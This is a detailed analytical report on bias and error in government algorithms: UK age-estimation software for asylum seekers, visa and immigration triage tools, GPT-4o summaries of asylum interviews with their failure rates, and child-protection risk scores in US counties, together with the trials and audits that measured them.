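Raising the cut-off increases the ratio fivefold but reduces the number of West African children harmed from 500 to 8. Rejecting a higher cut-off because of the ratio would be a mistake. A lower cut-off for Eastern Europeans would equalise the rates only by harming more of them, and a higher one for West Africans would mean treating people differently by origin. Correcting the two-year overestimate would remove the gap at every cut-off, but that requires better training data or a better model.

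Cognitec told the journalists that demographic differences affect every product the agency has tested, that the causes are complex and often lie in image quality, and that its own product has low bias compared with others of similar accuracy. It said it was diversifying its training and test data. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic gaps are falling among the newest products. With a cut-off age of 25, the best had a false positive rate of 1.7%.

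### The government's case

In its guide, the Home Office presents the software as an extra source of information that lets officers test their own judgement, and does not claim that it can determine anyone's age. It acknowledges that accuracy varies with ethnicity, skin tone, sex, place of birth and image quality, and that estimates are less precise for people aged between 16 and 18. Officers would not use the software on anyone they already accepted as a child. They would still make every decision themselves and would continue to treat a person as a child when in doubt. The software would not replace social workers' fuller assessments.

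The department also argues that a photograph is quick, cheap and much less intrusive than the bone X-rays and MRI scans it previously considered. No existing method can establish an exact age. An officer judging a stranger's age on a quayside, with many others waiting, may well do better with a second opinion if it is good enough.

The guide does not explain what an officer should do when the estimate contradicts their own impression. If an officer thinks a boy is an adult and the software puts him at 16, the estimate could prevent a mistake. If the officer is unsure and the software puts him at 23, the officer may lose the doubt that would have protected him and treat him as an adult. The Home Office could avoid this by using estimates only as evidence that someone is a child, but it has not committed to doing so.

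### How often officers are wrong

The strongest argument for the software is that the current system makes many mistakes. The Home Office reports that 17% of people first assessed as adults between July and December 2025 later turned out to be children. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* and others present this as the error rate of border officers, but the denominator makes it hard to interpret.

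| People first assessed as adults, July to December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,885 |
| No later assessment | 936 |
| Later assessment still pending | 377 |
| Later assessment confirmed that they were adults | 246 |
| Later assessment found that they were children | 326 |

The 17% is 326 divided by 1,885, which counts everyone without a new decision as correctly judged. Of the 572 people whose cases had been decided again by April 2026, 326 were children, or 57%. The 57% overstates the general error rate, because people who are plainly adults are less likely to seek or get another assessment. If the pending cases turn out like the decided ones, the total will rise to about 540 children, or 29% of the 1,885. Counting any children who never asked for a new assessment would raise it further.

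The table also covers all first assessments, including some by social workers, though border officers make most of them. The later assessments can also be wrong. Even so, the Home Office's chief inspector of borders and immigration found a similar pattern. According to Jha, the inspector reviewed 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. In 29 of them, officials had treated someone as an adult and a local authority had later decided the case. In 22 of those 29, the person was a child. The sample is small and has the same selection problem as the 57% figure.

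These percentages are not comparable with Cognitec's error rates, because the 17% is a share of the people judged to be adults (one minus precision), while the 70% is a share of the children (a false positive rate). The Home Office counted 3,720 first assessments in those six months, so 1,835 people were not judged to be adults. If all 1,835 were children, the human assessors wrongly judged 326 of 2,161 children to be adults, a rough false positive rate of 15%. The real rate is higher if some of the 1,835 were adults or if more of the pending cases turn out to be children.

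At a cut-off of 18, the software alone would probably do worse than the officers. But the officers apply a stricter standard, "significantly over 18", and the software should be judged by a similar one. With a cut-off in the low twenties and good photographs, it might wrongly classify fewer children as adults than the officers do. A test in which officers and software judged the same young people would settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

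The software's estimate is also less useful as a check if it repeats the officer's mistakes. Officers would use the software only on young people who already look too old to them. If hunger and months of travel have made a 16-year-old look 20 to an officer, the software may make the same error from the same face. Error rates for ordinary 16-year-olds, like those in the US data, may therefore be too low for this group. An officer whose guess matched the software's estimate would have little reason to suspect that both were wrong for the same reason.

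### What refugee and children's organisations want

The organisations that work with these children agree that the present system fails, but disagree about whether it should use the software at all. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, accepts that the software could help with initial decisions. In its June 2026 report, summarised in EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, the consortium points out that most unaccompanied children who claim asylum in the UK are 16 or 17, the ages at which the estimates are weakest. It also doubts that developers have tested existing products on young people who have lived through undernutrition, illness and trauma.

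The consortium wants the estimates to remain advisory and young asylum seekers to keep the benefit of the doubt. Before any use at the border, it asks for independent validation, open testing and assessments of the effects on data protection and children's rights. It also worries that automation bias will lead officers to give the estimates too much weight, which makes the promise that a human will decide less reassuring.

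Others want the plan dropped. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) argues that the plan severely endangers children's rights. *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* (Collings, 2026) reports that more than 60 organisations wrote to the border minister in June to object. The British Association of Social Workers told Local Government Lawyer that social workers are best placed to assess age and that the task should not be open to "shortcuts through artificial intelligence".

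The Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, proposes a change that needs no software. It wants officers to treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if they appear to be over 25, which was Home Office policy from 2019 to 2021. It also wants officers to tell the local authority whenever they judge a possible child to be an adult. Like a higher cut-off in the software, the 25 rule would send more adults to children's services, at least until social workers had assessed them. But it would cut the number of children in adult accommodation without the delay of a trial.

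Jha objects more to when the software would be used than to its accuracy. Officers would use it before a social worker is involved, and usually before a lawyer is. Their decision determines which protections the young person has from then on. Jha also argues that the government keeps the software outside most of the rules for high-risk AI by calling it "assistive".

### Trials before the planned start in 2027

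When the government announced the plan in July 2025, it told the UK Parliament that the software could be fully integrated into age assessments during 2026. It has since postponed this to 2027 and set aside 2026 for testing. Akhter Computers, a British IT company, holds the contract, with Cognitec as subcontractor. The contract is worth £322,000 and runs for three years from 1 June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*.

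The Home Office disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age estimation days before the July 2025 announcement. The department said it needed different expertise. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who had served on the committee, told The Independent that he suspected the department wanted to avoid criticism, and called the technology "hideously inaccurate". He had offered to review the leaked test's statistics, but the department declined. Denise Syndercombe-Court, a forensic geneticist who also sat on the committee, did not oppose the software in principle but had seen no evidence that its use would be fair and proportionate.

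It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the test and trial reports independently. The review will be useful only if the trials include enough young Africans who were photographed on arrival and whose ages are known from other evidence. Such people are scarce, because the software is meant for people whose ages nobody can document. The trials could use social workers' later assessments instead, but any errors in those assessments would then enter the test.

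WIRED asked the Home Office how it would train officers on the software's weaknesses, whether it would set standards for the photographs and what it was doing about the disparities by sex and origin. The department did not answer these questions directly, and it has not announced a cut-off. In October 2026 Foxglove, the legal campaign group behind the joint letter, accused the Home Secretary in *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) of refusing to publish the official impact assessments of the plan.

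## Sorting visa, immigration and asylum cases

In August 2020, facing a court case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the "streaming tool", an automated system that sorted visa applications by risk. The department now has software that picks out cases for immigration staff, and language models that summarise asylum interviews. There is much less evidence on whether these tools discriminate than there is for the welfare models, because the Home Office has not released the tools or enough results for outsiders to test them.

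### The visa streaming tool

The streaming tool had rated the risk of every entry visa application as red, amber or green since at least 2015, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Computer Weekly (2020) reported that an applicant's nationality could automatically produce a risk score.

Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, began a legal challenge to the streaming tool in June 2020. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that they argued the tool was irrational and discriminated under the Equality Act. The charity's barristers also argued that it encouraged confirmation bias, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). An official who sees a red rating may look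 for reasons to refuse and give less weight to evidence in the applicant's favour.

Ratings of this kind can reinforce themselves if they draw on past refusals. Suppose an office rates a nationality red if it refused more than 11% of that nationality's applications the year before. Officials refuse 10% of applications with a green rating but 15% of equally good applications with a red one, because the red rating makes them suspicious. If one bad year raises a country's refusal rate to 12%, its applicants get red ratings the next year and officials refuse 15% of them. The country then stays red every year, although its applicants are no worse than those from other countries.

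The office would have trouble noticing the mistake. A fraud investigation establishes whether a claim was wrong, but someone refused a visa never travels, so nobody learns whether they would have kept to its terms. It never became clear how far the real ratings worked like this, because the case ended before a court examined the tool.

On 3 August government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would suspend the tool from 7 August and redesign the process. The department promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments for any new system. It did not concede the main accusation, and the BBC reported that it rejected Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people".

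The challenge stopped the tool within about two months, but Trendall (2020) notes in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* that this happened without a court decision. The challenge therefore produced no ruling on when nationality may raise a visa applicant's risk rating, so refused applicants had none to rely on.

### IPIC: choosing which case to act on

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) searches migrants' records and suggests which case an official should look at next and what action to consider. The Home Office described the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information regulator, which ruled on a request for IPIC documents in its *Decision notice* (2024). Home Office staff write the tool's rules, which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. IPIC lists the results in order of priority,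 and managers can narrow them further. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation, and must enter any accepted action in another system before it takes effect.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about IPIC. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* lists some of the data IPIC processes, including migrants' health and vulnerabilities, time in detention, and location data from the GPS tags that some people on immigration bail must wear.

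Privacy International calls IPIC an AI tool, but the Home Office says that it "is not trained" and does no profiling. If the Home Office is right, IPIC cannot have learned bias from past cases. However, rules written by staff can also discriminate, as the Dutch student grants profile did.

The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC influences. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on bail. Privacy International found training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens who settled in the UK before Brexit. Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC suggests reviewing a person's bail conditions without suggesting what they should be. But being placed high in the queue for deportation is a disadvantage even if an official makes every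 later decision.

Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, but accepting is less work, so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the recommendations were right.

The Home Office uses a random sample to check its data and rules once a year, and has assessed IPIC's impact on equality. However, no published figures show how often IPIC recommends action against people of each nationality, or how often officials reject those recommendations. The regulator allowed the Home Office to withhold details of the rules because migrants could use them to avoid enforcement. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the rules secret, but it hardly applies to totals by nationality and sex, which would not help anyone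 avoid enforcement.

### Language models that summarise asylum claims

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can be 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide the claims. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, works like a chatbot. The official types a question, and the tool finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in the applicant's country.

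*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group on 12 October 2026, reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal opinion commissioned by the group stresses that both tools "create new text" rather than simply indexing the original. A summary can therefore omit or distort something the applicant said.

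The Home Office tested the tools in 2024. Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officials who used each tool with colleagues who did not:

| | Interview summaries | Country information |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
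| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Outcomes compared by | commonest nationality only | nationality and reason for claim |

Specialists read every interview summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then found that a similar proportion of decisions passed its quality checks with and without the tool. But officials never saw the summaries removed as faulty, so this result mostly reflects the effect of good summaries. It cannot show what happens when a summary omits, for example, the applicant's arrest.

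The test for unequal treatment was also weak. For the interview summaries, the Home Office compared outcomes with and without the tool only for the most common nationality, and found no significant difference. It had too few cases to test any other characteristic. Even this comparison could have missed a large effect. If half of the logged cases involved that nationality and officials granted half of those claims, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 16 percentage points between the grant rates of officials who used the tool and those who didn't.

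Outcomes for the country information tool were similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but the evaluation gives no figures for separate groups. The Home Office recommended wider monitoring after the pilots to find out whether either tool affected some groups differently.

None of these comparisons measured whether the summaries contained more mistakes for some applicants than for others. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that the risk of inaccuracy is higher for people whose first language is not English. This is plausible, since an interpreted account may contain odd phrasing or unclear references that a model misreads. But testing this prediction would require error rates by language, which nobody has published.

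### Faults after the rollout

All asylum decision-makers got the policy search in July 2025 and the interview summaries in April 2026. The Home Office no longer has specialists read every summary, and Open Rights Group found that they checked 0.3% between April and July.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports results obtained through freedom of information requests. Of 203 AI summaries, 139 passed review and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, which 30 of the 56 reviewed failed. Counting only those 30 gives a failure rate of about 15%, still above the 9% in the pilot.

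The figures are not directly comparable because the Home Office changed what counts as a fault. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In live use, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for consistency with the facts. Reviewers also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make it fail. Some summaries that passed may therefore have had serious omissions.

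The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth estimates from the department's monthly caseload that it produced roughly 70,000 in the first four months. If that is right and the 203 were typical, even the lower failure rate of 15% would mean about 10,000 faulty summaries. Breaking the existing checks down by language would show little about smaller groups, because a language spoken by a tenth of applicants would account for only about 20 of the 203.

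Open Rights Group says the summaries have no quality assurance, which is too strong given these checks. But the other safeguards are limited. Officials can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, so officials had to search for any fact they doubted. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it used AI.

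The Home Office's main defence is that trained officials make every decision and cannot rely on the tools alone. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the department repeated this to WIRED in October 2026 and said that it regularly monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations. Ministers also say that officials still read all the evidence.

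Illingworth questions how that fits with the time saved. In the pilot, officials with a summary reviewed the transcript 32% faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. He concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But officials may also read faster when they already know the outline of a case, and some told the evaluators that the summary helped them this way. The Home Office could test these two explanations by giving officials summaries with a known omission and recording how many notice it. In the pilot interviews, no official thought that the summary had influenced their decision, but people are poor judges of their own automation bias.

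### Secrecy as an obstacle to testing

The Home Office refused Open Rights Group's request for the instructions given to the summarising tool, details of staff training and an account of how the department tests quality. It also declined to give Foxglove the tool's equality impact assessment, as Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported. The department's own evaluation cites its equality assessments as evidence that the tools comply with the law, but outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

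The government has a public register of algorithms, but neither asylum tool appears on it. Illingworth found that the Home Office's only entry concerns visitor visas. The department said it had started developing the tools before registration became mandatory and was completing the records retrospectively.

A longer Open Rights Group report, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), followed on 27 October. It surveys the department's AI systems, from the planned age estimation software to a tool that flags possible sham marriages, and concludes that they encode discrimination into border control. For several of the systems, Chiusi infers this from how similar technology has performed elsewhere. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* quotes him on Cerberus, a risk assessment programme at the border. He asks how the public can judge whether it amounts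 to racial profiling without even knowing whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning. Without such information, outsiders can neither demonstrate nor rule out discrimination by Cerberus.

The Home Office could let outsiders test its tools without publishing them if it ran their code itself and shared only the totals, as Amsterdam did. The chief inspector of borders and immigration could also examine the tools inside the Home Office. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but has not confirmed an inspection.

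### Language models in the role of immigration officer

Researchers who cannot test an office's own tools can test public language models on invented cases. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) adapted an earlier experiment in which people imagined that they were US immigration officials and chose which of two applicants to admit. Mao and Zhao gave 10,000 pairs of applicant profiles to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Each profile listed nine traits, such as sex, country, education, command of English and reason for applying. They varied the traits at random so that they could measure the effect of each one separately.

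They used a standard statistical model of choice, which gives every trait a coefficient b. If two applicants differ in only one trait, the chance of choosing the applicant who has it is

e^b / (1 + e^b)

The table applies the formula to the published coefficients. For example, GPT-4's coefficient for being a man was −0.52, which gives a man a 37% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical woman.

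| Chance of choosing the first applicant | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 53% | 58% | 63% |
| German rather than Indian | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Iraqi rather than Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| Sudanese rather than Indian | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Fleeing persecution rather than joining family | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Needs an interpreter rather than fluent in English | 30% | 12% | 12% |

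The people in the original experiment were much less likely to choose Iraqi, Sudanese or Somali applicants. The models did not penalize these applicants, and GPT-4 chose Iraqis and Sudanese slightly more often than Indians. GPT-3.5 modestly favored Germans, French and Poles. Overall, country of origin had a small effect on the models' choices compared with education, work and language.

Both models did worse on language. They almost always rejected an applicant who needed an interpreter in favour of one who spoke fluent English, and they penalised the need for an interpreter much more heavily than people did. As in Rotterdam, language can act as a proxy for origin. A test that changed only the applicant's country would have found little bias against Iraqis and Sudanese, yet many of them would have been rejected because of their English. GPT-4 also rejected nearly everyone who had once entered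 the country without permission, which would be especially harmful to refugees with no legal way to travel.

When Mao and Zhao then questioned the models directly, the models' answers were less even-handed than their choices had been. GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, while both models rated Germany and France favourably for their stable economies and education. A model that chooses fairly when it answers with a single word may therefore still produce stereotypes when it writes a paragraph. This risk is relevant to the Home Office, which uses its models for writing.

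The experiment is only a rough guide to how real offices decide cases. Asylum officials decide whether one person needs protection, not which of two people is better, and the person's English has no bearing on that decision. Both models are also several generations old. Mao and Zhao measured each trait separately, so their results could miss a disadvantage that affected only, for example, Somali women.

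*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) sets out a newer test that comes closer to the Home Office's tools. It has 1,200 basic prompts, each in five versions that describe the person as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Some prompts ask a model to handle a case, such as a loan application or a refugee's claim that it must summarise for an official. The evidence is the same in every version and is ambiguous enough to support either outcome. The six models named for the test include GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

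Mohammad and Sheikh state in their limitations section that their numerical results are placeholders, and they label their charts as illustrative. These results include the gap given in the abstract, of 9 to 22 percentage points against Muslims on identical evidence. No completed experiment supports that gap, so it is not evidence of discrimination.

Their main measure would also need a correction before it could show bias. It averages the size of the difference between two versions of a case, regardless of which version does better. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so some difference will appear even without bias. If a model scored every case 0.4 or 0.6 at random, the average gap would be 10 points even though religion had no effect. Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report which group did worse, and that figure would average zero in this example.

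Testing for bias by changing one trait at a time is harder in asylum cases than in welfare cases, because an applicant's country and religion are often part of the evidence. The danger to a Christian convert, for example, depends on whether she comes from Iran or Italy. The Home Office could avoid this problem by keeping the facts the same and changing only how the applicant tells them, once in fluent English and once in the broken English of a badly interpreted interview. Repeating this many times would show whether the tool leaves out more of the facts when the English is poor.

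## Risk scores in child protection

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been much more open about its child protection software than the Home Office has about its asylum tools. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given county staff a risk score when someone reports a family for suspected neglect. The county has shared its records with outside researchers and gave one group the model's weights. The researchers' findings seem to conflict, partly because they compared the tool with different alternatives.

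### From the call to the decision

Schools, police, relatives and anonymous callers are among those who report families. State staff first separate out reports of abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. County staff called screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which mainly concern neglect. These reports make up 85% of those that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the tool.

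The screener reads the allegation, looks at the family's history and runs the tool. The model uses earlier child protection reports; court, jail and juvenile probation records; birth records; and, depending on the version, records of public benefits and mental health or addiction treatment. It covers everyone named in the report, including parents and other children in the home, and does not use race as an input.

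Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, but the screener never sees more than the highest score in the household. If that score is 18 or more and a child is under 16, the screen shows a "high risk" notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, the tool recommends no investigation, though the screener can order one anyway. In all other cases the screener sees the number and is free to decide whether to investigate. If there is an investigation, an investigator who does not see the score visits the home and has 60 days to finish.

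### Removal as a stand-in for harm

On its website, in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But the model was trained on a narrower outcome. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains elsewhere that the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years of the report.

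Removal and harm overlap, but the training data count a child as safe if nobody discovers the abuse, and a court's mistaken removal of a child counts as a correct prediction. Removal decisions can also reflect discrimination. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model that learns from such removals will tend to overestimate the danger to Black children. As in Rotterdam, the tool's effects can also feed into the training data for a later version.

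The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) offers some support for this choice. It tested a similar tool in a Colorado county against hospital records that the tool's developers had never seen. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The score therefore carries information about harm, even though it predicts removal.

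### Why poorer families have longer records

A parent who pays a private therapist probably leaves no trace in the county's data, while a parent who uses a public clinic does. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, analysed the county's records from 2010 to 2014 with the model in use in 2021. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports these shares of the households in the data:

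| | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Any record of eligibility for public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Any record in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Any record of juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| "High risk" under the county's rules | 33% | 20% |

These inputs never expire, so a night a parent once spent in jail still counts even if no conviction followed. Having qualified for public health insurance years ago also counts, even if the parent never used it.

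The ACLU also found people whose inputs were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of mental health or addiction treatment. Those with the record scored up to three points higher, enough to raise a score from 15 to 18 and trigger an investigation by default. This comparison is close to a counterfactual test, and it suggests that seeking public treatment for a disability can raise a family's risk score.

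Some of these records added very little accuracy. When the ACLU retrained the model without juvenile probation data, the chance that it gave a higher score to a child whom a court later removed from home than to one who stayed fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. The retrained model labelled over 10% fewer families with a probation record as high risk. Most of those previously labelled high risk kept the label, presumably because other inputs carried similar information.

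Showing only the highest score in each household makes high scores more common. If each child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of having at least one child score that high. Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real increase is smaller. Family size doesn't explain the racial gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

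The gap between 33% and 20% is a lack of statistical parity, but it doesn't measure how often the label was wrong. Poverty may also be a real sign of danger, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that it contributes to maltreatment. But agencies can mistake poverty for neglect. In a letter to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018), a critic cited the academic Virginia Eubanks, who argues that the model treats poverty as bad parenting. A family reported for living in an unheated flat may need help with the heating bill, and its record of needing help should not count as evidence against it the next time someone reports it. The ACLU had no data for the county's later version of the model, so the size of these effects may have changed.

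The evidence covers race, disability and poverty much better than sex or migration. Grimon and Mills compared girls with boys and Hispanic children with others, but none of these studies reports separate results for mothers or migrant families. Being a migrant could lower or raise a family's score. A newly arrived family has few local records, so its score may be low even if a child is in danger. A migrant family that has relied on public services for years may score high for the same reasons as other poor families.

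### Racial disparities with and without the tool

An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with those they would have made by strictly following the scores. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) reports that the study found racial bias in decisions based on the scores alone, and that screeners reduced this bias by overriding the scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool was not designed to work without people.

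They compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, using almost 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before it arrived, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if the report involved a Black child than if it involved only white children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards. Both studies can be right, because screeners with the tool may produce smaller disparities than the scores alone would, and smaller ones than screeners produced without the tool.

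The gap narrowed most among families scoring 18 to 20, for whom investigation is the default. The county began investigating more of these families, and the increase seems to have disproportionately affected white families. Across all scores, the gap narrowed sharply in the first year but later widened again, though the reduction among the highest-scoring families lasted.

The difference in removals within three months of a report also shrank by 1.7 percentage points from 3.5. For this estimate, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports, which the county always investigates, to account for other changes over time. The result is statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level.

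They also counted both kinds of error. The table converts their figures into errors per 1,000 neglect reports:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but removal within six months | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigation, but no removal within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigation, but no allegation confirmed | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

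For neglect reports, both errors became rarer in both groups, but reports about Black children remained more than twice as likely to end in a missed removal. A general trend probably does not explain the decline, because unnecessary investigations of abuse reports became more common over the same period. A before-and-after comparison still cannot rule out every other cause, and removal is an imperfect measure of error for the same reasons it is an imperfect label.

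### Randomised trials

Grimon and Mills avoided both problems by assigning families at random and measuring harm in hospital records. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of social workers in the Colorado county saw risk scores for some families and not for others. The trial included 4,681 children.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%, so this result is only suggestive on its own (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them.

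Without scores, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had worse results on this index than other children. With scores, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but this reduction could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a software error, which the 2026 version corrects.

In the trial, the tool also appeared to reduce needless scrutiny of Black families. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black. With the tool, the rates were similar. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

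*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen. The extra placements may have protected children. But if a model predicts foster care and its scores also lead to more foster care, the model will look more accurate than it is.

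*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems* cites a study of another tool, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, that found no reduction in later maltreatment.

### Missed danger and needless investigations

A missed case can leave a child with someone who injures or kills them. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Needless investigations do less damage but are far more common. By the table's measure, for every missed removal, Allegheny County still carried out about 15 investigations without a removal among Black children and about 30 among white children.

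How many needless investigations are acceptable depends on how much worse a missed case is. Let p be the probability that a child is in danger, M the harm of missing that child and N the harm of a needless investigation. If an investigation always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

p > N / (M + N)

If a needless investigation is as bad as a missed case, the agency should investigate only when the risk is above 50%. In the Colorado county, even the top score of 20 meant only a 48% chance of removal. If a missed case is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9%, and a score of 15, which meant a 14% chance of removal, is enough. A low threshold is reasonable because a missed case can mean a child's death, but poor families then bear most of the needless investigations. A county that sets a low threshold should therefore make its visits less threatening and more useful.

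An investigation can help a child even if the child is not removed from home. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above and just below the risk score at which investigation becomes the default. In the two months after the report, those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive care. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail, and investigations can cause stress and distrust because families fear losing their children. The benefit applies to children near the threshold and may not extend to those with low scores.

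### Whether a human really decides

Allegheny County says the tool supports professional judgement rather than replacing it. The Swedish benefits agency similarly said that an investigator always made the final decision. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, tested this kind of assurance using verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Teams first discussed each report and reached a view, then looked up the score if the trial had given them access to it.

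Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score agreed with their view, they never questioned it. When it disagreed, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the model gave too much weight to old records or did not account for the current allegation. They closed one case without an investigation despite a score of 19, because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

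Only two decisions changed because of a score (16 in one case, 20 in the other), both towards more scrutiny. Overall, there was no significant link between scores and decisions. But the sample was small, and its margin of error is wide enough that ten extra points could raise the odds of an investigation by about 80%. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them.

Workers in Douglas County made the decisions themselves, which protected families from bad scores but left the workers' own mistakes largely uncorrected. Because workers accepted any score that matched their view, a biased score could reinforce a biased judgement.

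The results differ from those of the hospital trial, perhaps because teams in that trial looked up the score before they discussed what to do. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often either, but their notes suggest that the score led them to think more about how a family's circumstances had changed. A score can therefore influence decisions even when workers do not follow it.

Allegheny's high-risk notice is stronger than either arrangement because a screener needs a supervisor's approval to go against it. Even so, when a technical fault produced some incorrect scores, screeners there were less likely to follow the wrong ones, according to a study that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. Parents cannot spot such errors because families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center website.

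### Where the tools stand in 2026

In October 2026, Allegheny County's website still presented its tool as in use. The county's human services director, Erin Dalton, acknowledges that the data contain biases but argues that workers' decisions are less biased with the tool than when they rely on instinct alone, according to StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* (2025). Idaho planned to introduce a model statewide in March 2026.

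The US government is encouraging more states to follow. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief by the federal Administration for Children and Families, recommends such models for screening calls, supervising investigations and matching children with carers. In May the agency offered states $6 million for predictive systems, StateScoop reported. The brief cites randomised trials, but those in Colorado and Pennsylvania tested scores only in decisions about reports of maltreatment, so they are weak support for using models to match children with carers.

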